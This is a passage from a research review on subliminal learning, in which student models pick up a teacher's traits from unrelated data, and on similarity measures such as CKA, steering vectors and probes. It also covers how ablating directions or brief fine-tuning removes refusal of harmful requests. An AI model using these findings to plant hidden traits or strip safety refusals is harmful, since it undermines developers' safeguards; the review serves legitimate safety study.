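At the highest rate shown, the teacher still recognised digits well, but the student learned nothing from it. CKA fell only from 0.96 to 0.89 while the student's accuracy fell by 46 points.

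At a CKA of 0.89, more than half of the transfer remained in the experiment that varied the starting weights, but none remained in the one that varied the learning rate. So global CKA can track transfer closely within one experiment without giving a threshold that works in another.

Chauhan and Shah argue that the student of the fast-learning teacher failed because the models were no longer aligned, not because the auxiliary logits had lost their information. They estimate that these logits carried 1.79 bits about which digit was in an image, compared with 1.84 bits for a slower-learning teacher. But they measured this on real digits, and the student was trained only on noise, so the logits could have remained informative about digits while becoming much less useful on noise. An untrained network would be a helpful baseline, since its random weights might also preserve a lot of information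 about the digits.

Their experiment with several teachers has the same limitation. Averaging the auxiliary logits of two teachers with different starting weights lowered the student's accuracy from 64.3% to 34.8%, and averaging those of five teachers lowered it to 19.8%. The estimated information about digits hardly changed. This fits their explanation, but averaging also dilutes the signal from the one teacher that matches the student.

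They also froze one layer of the student at a time during distillation. Accuracy was 42.3% with nothing frozen, 15.2% with the first layer frozen, and 38.2% with the output layer frozen. The student therefore learns mostly by changing how it processes the image. It has little to learn in the output layer, because its auxiliary weights already match the teacher's. Replacing the whole output layer with new random weights stopped transfer completely, and replacing only the auxiliary weights lowered accuracy by 26.3 points.

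*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a network with one hidden layer. The student reached 75.2% when all its weights could change, 73.1% when only the hidden layer could, and 8.4% when only the auxiliary output weights could.

Chauhan and Shah's unmodified student scored 54.3%, 42.3% and 64.3% in different experiments, each averaged over five seeds. They attribute the differences to the choice of seeds. Accuracy does vary a lot between individual seeds, ranging from 26% to 76% across 100 runs in a similar experiment by Kitkana and Arora. But a 22-point gap between two five-seed averages would be unusual from the choice of seeds alone, so some other setting may have differed. Comparisons within one of Chauhan and Shah's experiments are safer than comparisons between them.

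### Why overall similarity works for digits

Global CKA tracks transfer almost perfectly in Chauhan and Shah's study, although Okatan and colleagues call it misleading. One reason for the difference is that the trait is a much larger part of what CKA measures in Chauhan and Shah's study. They computed CKA on images of digits, and the trait was the ability to recognise digits. The directions that separate the ten digits probably account for much of the variation in the activations, so CKA restricted to those directions might give nearly the same scores, but Chauhan and Shah didn't compute it. Their result supports overall alignment as a predictor of transfer, but it isn't evidence against the subspace claim.

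The students' training also differs. In the seed study, imitating the public task could make every student similar to the teacher, with or without the trait. The digit student is trained only to match three arbitrary numbers on noise, so it is unlikely to resemble the teacher on real digits unless it acquires some of the features the teacher uses to recognise them.

This makes cause and effect hard to separate. Chauhan and Shah don't specify whether they computed CKA before or after distillation. If they computed it afterwards, the successful students may have resembled the teacher because they had learned to recognise digits. Adding noise to the starting weights could also have lowered both CKA and accuracy without either affecting the other.

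CKA also can't fully determine the student's accuracy. The student's untrained digit outputs act as a fixed decoder, so rotating the activations in its second hidden layer would reduce accuracy to about chance but leave CKA unchanged. A shared basis is therefore a reasonable choice for this kind of transfer.

The amount of transfer also depends on how many outputs the student imitates. In Li and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose steeply as they added auxiliary outputs, then levelled off at five to ten. Chauhan and Shah reached 92.6% with about half as many auxiliary logits as hidden neurons. The seed study used only one number per sentence, which may have been too little to pass the private label on to a fresh student, however well aligned the models were.

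Chauhan and Shah warn that the thresholds they found are specific to their architecture. They haven't tested whether CKA works as a warning sign in realistic distillation.

### A theorem about weights

Cloud and colleagues' theorem explains why a student can learn digits from noise. As Chauhan and Shah summarise it, if the student and teacher start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's on average, whatever the inputs are.

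The argument is short if the student minimises squared error. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and Δ the small change the teacher made to its weights while learning the trait. On any input, this changes the teacher's outputs by about *J*Δ, where *J* contains the derivative of each output with respect to each weight. The student is still at θ₀, so *J*Δ is also the gap between the two models' outputs. A training step with learning rate η, which reduces this gap, changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The dot product of the student's change with the teacher's is:

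Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖²

This can't be negative. To a first approximation, if the teacher's outputs on that input have changed, the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction. If the teacher learned the trait in a single gradient step, the student's step also reduces the error on the trait, even when the inputs are unrelated to it.

The argument requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights for two reasons. *J* is then the same for both models, and the gap between their outputs comes only from what the teacher learned. If the starting weights differ, most of the gap may come from the difference between two random networks, and closing it won't necessarily move the student along Δ.

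The theorem covers the direction of one small step, not how much of the trait the student acquires over a whole training run. In practice the teacher moves much further than that. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the change in its first-layer weights was 41% as large as the original weights, measured by overall length, and the student still learned from it.

Kitkana and Arora found that the update that helped the student imitate the teacher also pointed towards better digit recognition at 78% of steps on average. The overlap was small, with an average cosine of 0.0075. Two random directions in a network of that size would typically have a cosine of about 0.002, positive or negative. Removing this overlap stopped transfer, so small but persistent agreement was enough to teach the student.

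Kitkana and Arora tested a gentler intervention, which had much less effect. They penalized the student for moving its auxiliary outputs away from their starting values, then gradually removed the penalty. This reduced the overlap early in training, but final accuracy was still 49.0%, compared with 55.3% without the penalty. Li and colleagues suggest that a weak overlap can have a large effect because the part that consistently points towards the trait accumulates over many steps, while the noise from other training examples and changes in the weights cancels out.

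These results are about weights and training updates, so they don't specifically support either global CKA or subspace CKA. They explain why shared starting weights help, but it is less clear whether shared weights are necessary. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues wrote that subliminal learning occurs only when the teacher and student share a base model. The abstract of the *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, also includes "behaviourally matched" base models. Models that behave alike don't necessarily have matching weights, so the argument above doesn't cover them.

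The digit experiments suggest that some shared weights matter more for transfer than others. Li and colleagues' student scored 9.5%, about chance, when it started from different weights than its teacher. Brockers and colleagues got transfer with entirely new hidden layers, but they kept the output layers matched. The two results are compatible if Li and colleagues' student had a new output layer as well as new hidden layers.

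### One direction in language models

The best evidence for a trait-specific direction comes from language models that share a base. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* compares two vectors. The teacher vector is the average change in a model's activations when it receives an instruction such as "You love cats" instead of a neutral one. The student vector is the average change in activations from training on the teacher's number sequences.

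During training, the cosine between the two vectors rose steadily. It stayed at about 0.1 for students that trained on numbers from a model with a neutral instruction. Every vector came from prompts about number sequences, so a high cosine could reflect something common to all the traits. To remove this shared part, the researchers subtracted the average across traits from each vector. The teacher and student vectors for the same trait still matched closely, while those for different traits typically had a cosine near 0.

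They also intervened on these vectors:

- **In the student.** They reset its activations along the student vector to the base model's values. This removed more than half of the trait behaviour.
- **In the teacher.** They removed the teacher vector while the teacher was writing its number sequences. This prevented nearly all of the transfer.
- **Without the instruction.** They added the teacher vector to the base model and used it to write the sequences. Students trained on those sequences acquired the trait.

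These tests show that the direction contributes to transfer, which the seed study's correlations could not show. But the direction doesn't explain all of the transfer, because in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding the student vector to the base model reproduced only part of the preference for cats.

Alignment along a direction also isn't enough to produce a trait, because the direction must affect what the model does. When the researchers steered a teacher with a random vector, its student learned the vector, but there was no meaningful trait to transfer. Students also learned vectors for baby talk and Gen Z slang, even though these only weakly affected the teacher.

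Across 16 animals, students acquired a stronger preference when the teacher vector was better at producing that preference in the base model (rank correlation 0.75). Tang and colleagues found a similar association in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, but could no longer detect it after accounting for how strongly each teacher preferred the animal. A stronger teacher preference could therefore explain both the more effective vector and the stronger student preference, without one causing the other.

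*Subliminal Steering* (2026) also provides evidence that a trait's location can pass from teacher to student. The study varied the layer at which steering of the teacher began. In four models, when steering started at a later layer, the student's alignment with the steering vector peaked at a correspondingly later layer. Madl's edit of a single output row also points to a specific location, but in the weights instead of the activations.

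Within a layer, the signal may be spread across many neurons. Li and colleagues trained students of a Qwen model biased toward cats to match only a few randomly chosen coordinates of its 3,584-dimensional activations. Students that matched two to five coordinates chose cats 50–63% of the time, compared with about 6% for those that matched one and about 3% for an unbiased model. A direction with some weight on most neurons would fit this result, since almost any small sample of coordinates would include part of it.

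The direction may encode more than the intended trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) trained students of a model that processes both text and images. The students saw only number sequences, but in 53 of 56 cases their representations of unrelated images shifted towards images of the teacher's trait. Adding a student's average change on text to every token in the base model produced 211% of the student's own image shift, as one would expect if much of the change were a fixed vector.

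For owls and the colour crimson, the image shift was about the same whether the teacher loved them, hated them or was only told to think about them. In text, students of cat-loving teachers named a cat as an animal they loved 42% of the time and students of cat-hating teachers 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. For cats, the students seem to have picked up mainly the topic, not the teacher's attitude. But students of teachers that hated owls or crimson rarely named those as favourites.

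A change in activations also doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. Amjith and colleagues used their students to interpret prompts for an image generator. Students with an animal trait made that animal appear more often. Students with a colour trait shifted towards their colour internally, but it barely increased in the generated images. The colours might count as transferred under the seed study's definition, which needs only a readable trait, but they would not under a definition based on the generated images.

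### A shift that CKA does not detect

The steering results support the idea of a trait direction, but not the use of subspace CKA to measure it. If a student adds the same vector to its activations for every input, CKA's centering step removes that vector.

Suppose a base model's scores along the cat direction are 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four prompts. A cat-loving teacher's scores are each 5 higher, at 6, 7, 8 and 9. One student acquires the same shift, and another stays the same as the base model. After centering, the teacher and both students have scores of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Subspace CKA with the teacher is therefore 1 for both students, although only one has acquired the preference. If nothing else in the activations changed, global CKA would also be 1 for both.

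Real shifts aren't perfectly constant, and later layers may respond differently to different inputs, so the scores could change a little. But a researcher looking for this kind of trait should compare average activations, as the cosine between the teacher and student vectors does. An ordinary trait probe has a similar problem, because a constant preference doesn't divide the prompts into two classes. The researcher would have to create them, for example by collecting activations with and without the teacher's instruction.

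Digit recognition is different because learning it changes how a network separates its inputs. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* tested whether a constant shift could explain the digit experiment. The student could change only its biases, the constants added to each neuron's input, and its accuracy stayed close to 10%. To learn the digits, the student had to change how it responded to different images, which CKA can detect. The seed study's private label also varies from sentence to sentence, so CKA is better suited to that label than to a general preference for cats.

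### Transfer between different models

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* also tested transfer between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a model from a different family. The table shows how often students named the teacher's favourite animal, with the rate before training in brackets:

| Teacher and student | Cat | Dog | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo teacher, Qwen student | 1.2% (2.0%) | 5.2% (10.1%) | 2.6% (8.4%) |
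| Qwen teacher, OLMo student | 1.7% (1.5%) | 13.2% (11.9%) | 6.2% (11.3%) |

When the teacher and student were copies of the same Qwen model, the rate for cats rose from 2.0% to 67.7%. Qwen models of other sizes gained at most 0.7 percentage points from the same teacher's numbers, and the researchers conclude that transfer to those models didn't occur.

Their explanation is that a vector for cats affects a model's number sequences in ways specific to that model. To test this, they steered each model with its own trait vectors and measured how well it predicted the other's text. Steering OLMo this way made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. This result fits their explanation, but the test didn't compare the trait directions themselves, which would require a way to match the two models' coordinates. So we can't conclude that poor alignment between trait subspaces caused the transfers to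 fail.

Tang and colleagues separated some of the things that make two models "the same" by using PolyPythia, a set of small language models trained with different seeds. Some of these models share their starting weights but saw the training data in a different order. Tang and colleagues trained many students on number sequences under different settings and counted how many ended with a higher probability for the teacher's animal than any control student:

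| What the teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared initial weights clearly helped transfer, but they weren't necessary. Copies of the same initial network transferred much less after seeing the data in a different order, so shared initial weights alone don't produce the full effect. The medians exclude students that didn't beat every control, so they overstate the typical gain when transfer was rare.

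The pattern was different in a set of small OLMo models, where sharing the teacher's starting weights gave no apparent advantage over sharing its training text. Of the students that shared only the starting weights, 37% beat every control, compared with 48% of those that shared only the training text. The median gain was 2.1 points in the first group and 3.4 points in the second.

These small effects don't necessarily contradict the failed transfers between the larger Qwen and OLMo models. Tang and colleagues searched many training settings for any sign of transfer, and a gain of one or two points is easy to miss in a few runs. Their models were also much smaller and hadn't been trained to follow instructions.

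Part of the signal may be how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that preserved only these frequencies. Between copies of the same model, the random sequences kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. These results don't show that the same frequencies carry a preference between different models.

Transfer between two models could also be much stronger in one direction than in the other. Some models were good teachers but poor students, or the reverse. Global CKA between two base models is the same whichever one is the teacher, so it can't explain this difference. Subspace CKA can change when the models swap roles, because it uses the teacher's trait direction. But these seed comparisons measure only the probability a student assigns to the animal, so they don't show whether subspace CKA would predict which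 model is the better teacher.

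## What have subspace comparisons found in large language models?

Researchers have also compared subspaces in language models with billions of parameters, whereas BERT-tiny has about four million. They found that two subspaces can be nearly perpendicular and still give similar scores, and that unrelated models agree about correct answers far more than chance. But none of the three main studies includes a teacher and a student, and only one examines anything like a trait.

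### What a model knows and what it answers

Language models sometimes choose the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question even though a probe can identify the right one from their activations. Park and colleagues studied this in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on eleven benchmarks (sets of test questions). At each layer, they trained a *knowledge probe* to predict the correct option and a *prediction probe* to predict the option the model would choose. They showed each question with its options in several orders, so that the correct answer appeared equally often in each position.

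On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Llama was right 56.7% of the time and its knowledge probe 76.3%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, they scored almost the same (85.0% and 85.2%). The gap was largest on BBQ-Age, which tests for stereotypes about age, where Llama scored 59.9% and its probe 89.1%.

The probe's lead may not come entirely from knowledge that the model failed to use. About half the questions in BBQ have "undetermined" as the correct answer, and Llama chose it much less often. Park and colleagues suggest that the model is biased toward definite answers. But the probe was trained on thousands of BBQ prompts, so it could have learned how often "undetermined" is correct.

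They then compared the two probes' subspaces on the three benchmarks where the probe and the model disagreed most. The average principal angle was 60–80 degrees in the middle layers and nearly 90 in the later layers, close to the 88.7 degrees they found for random subspaces. By that measure, the two subspaces are almost unrelated in the later layers, but subspace CKA there was 0.4–0.8, well above the random baseline of about 0.2.

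Both projections come from the same activations, so global CKA is 1 by definition and could not have revealed any of this.

### Why the angle and CKA disagree

Unlike the angle between two directions, CKA depends on how the activations vary. Suppose activations vary independently along three perpendicular directions, with a standard deviation of 5 along the first and 1 along each of the others. The knowledge direction is (0.3, 0.954, 0) and the prediction direction is (0.3, 0, 0.954), so they are 85 degrees apart.

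The shared first direction contributes (0.3 × 5)² = 2.25 to the variance of each probe's score, and the unshared part contributes 0.91. The correlation between the scores is therefore 2.25/3.16 = 0.71, and CKA is 0.51, even though the probes' weights overlap only slightly. Park and colleagues say this kind of uneven variation is why their two measures differ.

CKA can also be close to 0 for directions that are only 60 degrees apart, such as (0.707, 0.707, 0) and (0.707, 0, 0.707), if the activations hardly vary along the first axis.

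A high CKA still doesn't show why the two probes' outputs agree. The correct answer and the model's answer are the same whenever the model is right, so those questions alone could produce much of the similarity. Park and colleagues didn't remove this shared information or any other task information before computing CKA. A simple check would be to repeat the calculation on only the questions the model got wrong.

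The same overlap complicates their main correlation. Across eight benchmarks, the angle between the subspaces was larger where the knowledge probe and the model disagreed more often. The rank correlation was 0.976 for Llama and 0.619 for Qwen, though the Qwen result isn't statistically significant with only eight benchmarks. They conclude that misaligned subspaces are systematically related to the gap between what a model knows and what it answers.

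A model's accuracy could explain both. If it gets 85% of the questions right, the two probes are trained on the same label for 85% of them, which should bring the probes' directions closer together. High accuracy also leaves less room for the knowledge probe to disagree with the model. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy and its agreement with the probe, calculated from their table of eleven benchmarks, is about 0.69 for Llama and 0.88 for Qwen.

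To test this explanation, a researcher could replace each of the model's wrong answers with a randomly chosen wrong option and refit the prediction probe. If the angle stayed the same, the angle would reflect accuracy and not anything specific about how the model arrives at its answers.

### Writing one probe's answer into the other's subspace

Park and colleagues also intervened on the prediction subspace. Their method, KAPPA, makes the smallest change to an activation *h* that gives the prediction probe the same scores as the knowledge probe:

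*h*′ = *h* + *W*ₚ(*W*ₚᵀ*W*ₚ)⁻¹(*s*ₖ − *s*ₚ)

The columns of *W*ₚ are the prediction probe's weight vectors, and *s*ₖ and *s*ₚ are the knowledge and prediction probes' scores for that input. In the main experiments, the researchers strengthened the edit by first multiplying *s*ₖ by 30 when editing one layer, or by 10 when editing three or six layers.

Editing six layers raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%, and Qwen's from 58.8% to 64.1%. Adding a fixed steering vector instead raised Llama's accuracy to only 62.3%. So changing activations inside the prediction subspace changes the models' answers, which the angles and CKA scores could not show.

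It is less clear that the edit helps the model use its own knowledge. KAPPA predicts the answer with a probe trained on correct answers, then pushes the model to give that prediction, even if the model's own answer is better. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, a larger model, Qwen3 14B, was right 63.5% of the time, while its knowledge probe was right only 56.6% of the time. Editing one layer raised agreement between the model and the probe from 63.5% to 73.8%, but the model's accuracy fell to 53.0%.

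The edit also leaves both subspaces and the angle between them unchanged. It only changes an input's position within the prediction subspace, so it can't test whether a large angle causes wrong answers. The study doesn't report the same edit in a random subspace of equal size, which would show how much of the effect is specific to the chosen directions.

Probes from one benchmark often helped little on another, with some exceptions between similar benchmarks. For example, using the TruthfulQA probes on BBQ-Age raised Llama's agreement with the knowledge probe by 5.7 percentage points. This raises the question of whether each benchmark has its own subspace for correct answers, and whether different models share it.

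### Correct answers in 50 models

*Same Benchmark, Same Subspace* (Kim and Lee, 2026) compared the subspaces that linearly separate correct answers in 50 models. The models came from six architecture families and differed in their post-training. The benchmarks were MMLU (school and professional subjects), MedQA (medical exam questions) and AGIEval (exams designed for humans).

On a single benchmark, the subspaces were strongly aligned even between models with unrelated architectures. Similarity reached 0.87, compared with about 0.001 for random subspaces. Subspaces for different benchmarks were nearly perpendicular, but they partly overlapped when the benchmarks required similar skills. Kim and Lee conclude that the benchmark determines this structure more than the model does.

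Kim and Lee used a *Gram cosine* for this comparison because it doesn't depend on the models' coordinates. A shared basis would not work, since the neurons of models from different families don't correspond and often differ in number.

A Gram matrix is a table of dot products, like the tables of similarities between inputs behind CKA. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) describes such tables as a standard way to remove dependence on coordinates. For a subspace, the usual construction projects each model's activations *Z* onto that model's own basis *U* and computes:

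*G* = (*ZU*)(*ZU*)ᵀ

Each entry of *G* compares two inputs inside the subspace, so the table has the same size for every model given the same inputs. The similarity between two models is the cosine between their tables. With centered activations, this equals subspace CKA computed with each model's own basis, so it can't show whether a probe from one model would work on the other.

Shared labels can raise own-basis scores, especially on the questions used to fit the probes, but they are unlikely to explain a score of 0.87 on new questions. Suppose each model has a single direction, the correct answer is all that the two models' probe scores have in common, and those scores are normally distributed within each class. To reach 0.87, each model's probe scores would need a correlation of about 0.97 with the correct answer, which would make both probes right more than 99.9% of the time. Models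 at the top of the range therefore probably share something else, such as which questions are hard for them.

The random baseline also doesn't show whether the models agree more inside the subspace than overall. If the same pairs had a global CKA of 0.87, restricting the comparison to correct answers would have shown no additional agreement. Removing task information first would remove what the comparison is meant to measure, because the task defines the subspace. Kim and Lee found the subspaces with linear readouts of frozen activations, so alignment between the subspaces doesn't establish that the models use them to answer.

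### Why benchmarks might have different subspaces

A smaller comparison also found little overlap between benchmarks. In each of five models, *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found one direction for correct answers on ARC-Challenge, one for MMLU's high-school biology questions and one for TruthfulQA. No two directions in the same model had a cosine above 0.31, and most cosines were between −0.17 and 0.17.

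This is close to perpendicular, but the directions may still be related. In a layer with 2,000 neurons, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative, so a cosine of 0.15 would be well above chance. Scores along nearly perpendicular directions can also be strongly correlated, as the three-direction example shows.

Benchmarks also differ in wording, length and format, and a probe might use those differences. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) trained probes on the activations of five models to distinguish eight MMLU subjects that mainly test knowledge from eight that mainly test reasoning. On subjects left out of training, the probes scored 0.78–0.81, where 1 is perfect. A classifier given only short sequences of characters from the prompts did almost as well, scoring 0.77.

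The activations therefore added little to what was already visible in the text. That experiment classified kinds of question, not correct answers, so it doesn't refute Kim and Lee. But researchers need a similar control before they can claim that a benchmark has its own subspace because it requires its own kind of reasoning. One option is to rewrite one benchmark's questions in the style of another and see whether the subspace changes.

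### Refusal and the contrast with a base model

Lee and colleagues come closest to studying a trait. They examined refusal of harmful requests, a behavior developers add by training a base model further. Using 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless instructions of matching length, they applied contrastive principal component analysis to find directions along which activations vary more in the further-trained model than in its base.

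The first contrastive direction clearly separated harmful from harmless prompts. To test whether this direction also affects refusal, they removed it at the layer where separation was strongest while the model responded to 100 harmful requests. They did the same with the difference of means, the largest ordinary principal component and a random direction. The table shows how often each model refused. An asterisk marks a decrease whose 95% interval is entirely below the original model's.

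| Model | Nothing removed | Contrastive direction | Difference of means | Largest component | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 17% | 14% | 2%* | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86% | 86% | 68%* | 84% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4% | 5% | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96% | 96% | 92% | 93% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 31% | 9%* | 13%* | 8%* | 28% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 22% | 11% | 6%* | 17% | 21% |

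The first four rows are the main models. Removing the contrastive direction didn't reduce refusal in any of them, although the direction was very good at separating prompts the models should refuse from those they should answer. Removing it clearly reduced refusal only in Mistral-7B-v0.2, where removing either of the other two non-random directions did too. So a direction can separate the two kinds of prompt without having much effect on whether the model refuses.

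These tests could miss a real effect, because later layers may restore what the researchers removed at one layer, and Mistral-7B-v0.3 refused too rarely for them to detect a decrease. Removing a random direction is also a weak control, because it changes the activations much less than removing the largest component does. In Llama, removing the fourth-largest component raised refusal from 14% to 32%, which shows that edits to this layer can raise refusal as well as lower it.

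### A similarity score for the whole representation

Lee and colleagues also computed CKA between every pair of their four main models. They compared all of each model's activations at the layer where its separation was strongest, not just the contrastive directions, so the result is ordinary global CKA. It doesn't show whether the models agree more or less within the refusal-related subspace. They used the contrast with the base models to remove general language information when finding directions, but not to correct the CKA scores.

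As a control, they shuffled the prompts in one model and recomputed CKA. No shuffled score reached the real one for any pair (*p* < 0.001). This test is easy to pass with many prompts. If they used all 1,000 prompts and each model had an effective dimension of 50, the average shuffled score would be only 0.05. Any two models that represent similar sentences in similar ways would score higher than that, whether or not they refuse anything.

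Two other comparisons would be more informative. Shuffling prompts separately within the harmful and harmless groups would show whether the models agree on more than the difference between the groups. Computing CKA between the four base models would show how much of the similarity existed before refusal training.

Lee and colleagues also combined their measurements into a score that is meant to predict how easily further training will undo refusal:

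Σ_ℓ (ℓ/*L*) · |*d*_ℓ| · (1 − |*c*_ℓ|)

For layer ℓ of *L*, *d*_ℓ is the separation along the contrastive direction and *c*_ℓ is that direction's cosine with the difference of means. A higher score should mean that refusal is more fragile. This prediction was tested by training models on up to 200 harmless instructions. Qwen-2.5-7B initially complied with none of the harmful test requests, but complied with all of them after training on ten harmless examples.

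Five of the models trained this way were safe at the start, and Gemma-2-9B had the lowest score of the five. After 200 examples, it complied with 68% of harmful requests on average, while the other four complied with all of them. But Gemma had complied with every request after 10, 25, 50, 100 and 150 examples. With five models, the one with the lowest score would also be the most resistant by chance one time in five.

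### Competence is not a transferred trait

The first two studies concern competence at answering questions. Models can be expected to give the same correct answers because they learn from similar texts about the same facts, but this is no reason to expect them all to name owls as the best animal. The similarity that Kim and Lee found between unrelated models therefore doesn't suggest that a trait would pass easily between them.

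Their measure is still relevant to traits because they used it to find strong agreement between models that don't share coordinates. The fresh students in Okatan and colleagues' study might therefore also agree with their teacher more than the shared-basis scores suggest.

Park and colleagues' experiments are also relevant because, if a model can encode the correct answer and still give another, a student could likewise encode a trait without acting on it.

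Refusal is more like a trait, because it is a disposition that further training adds and can remove. But developers openly trained these models to refuse similar requests, so any resemblance between the models needn't have come from one learning from another.
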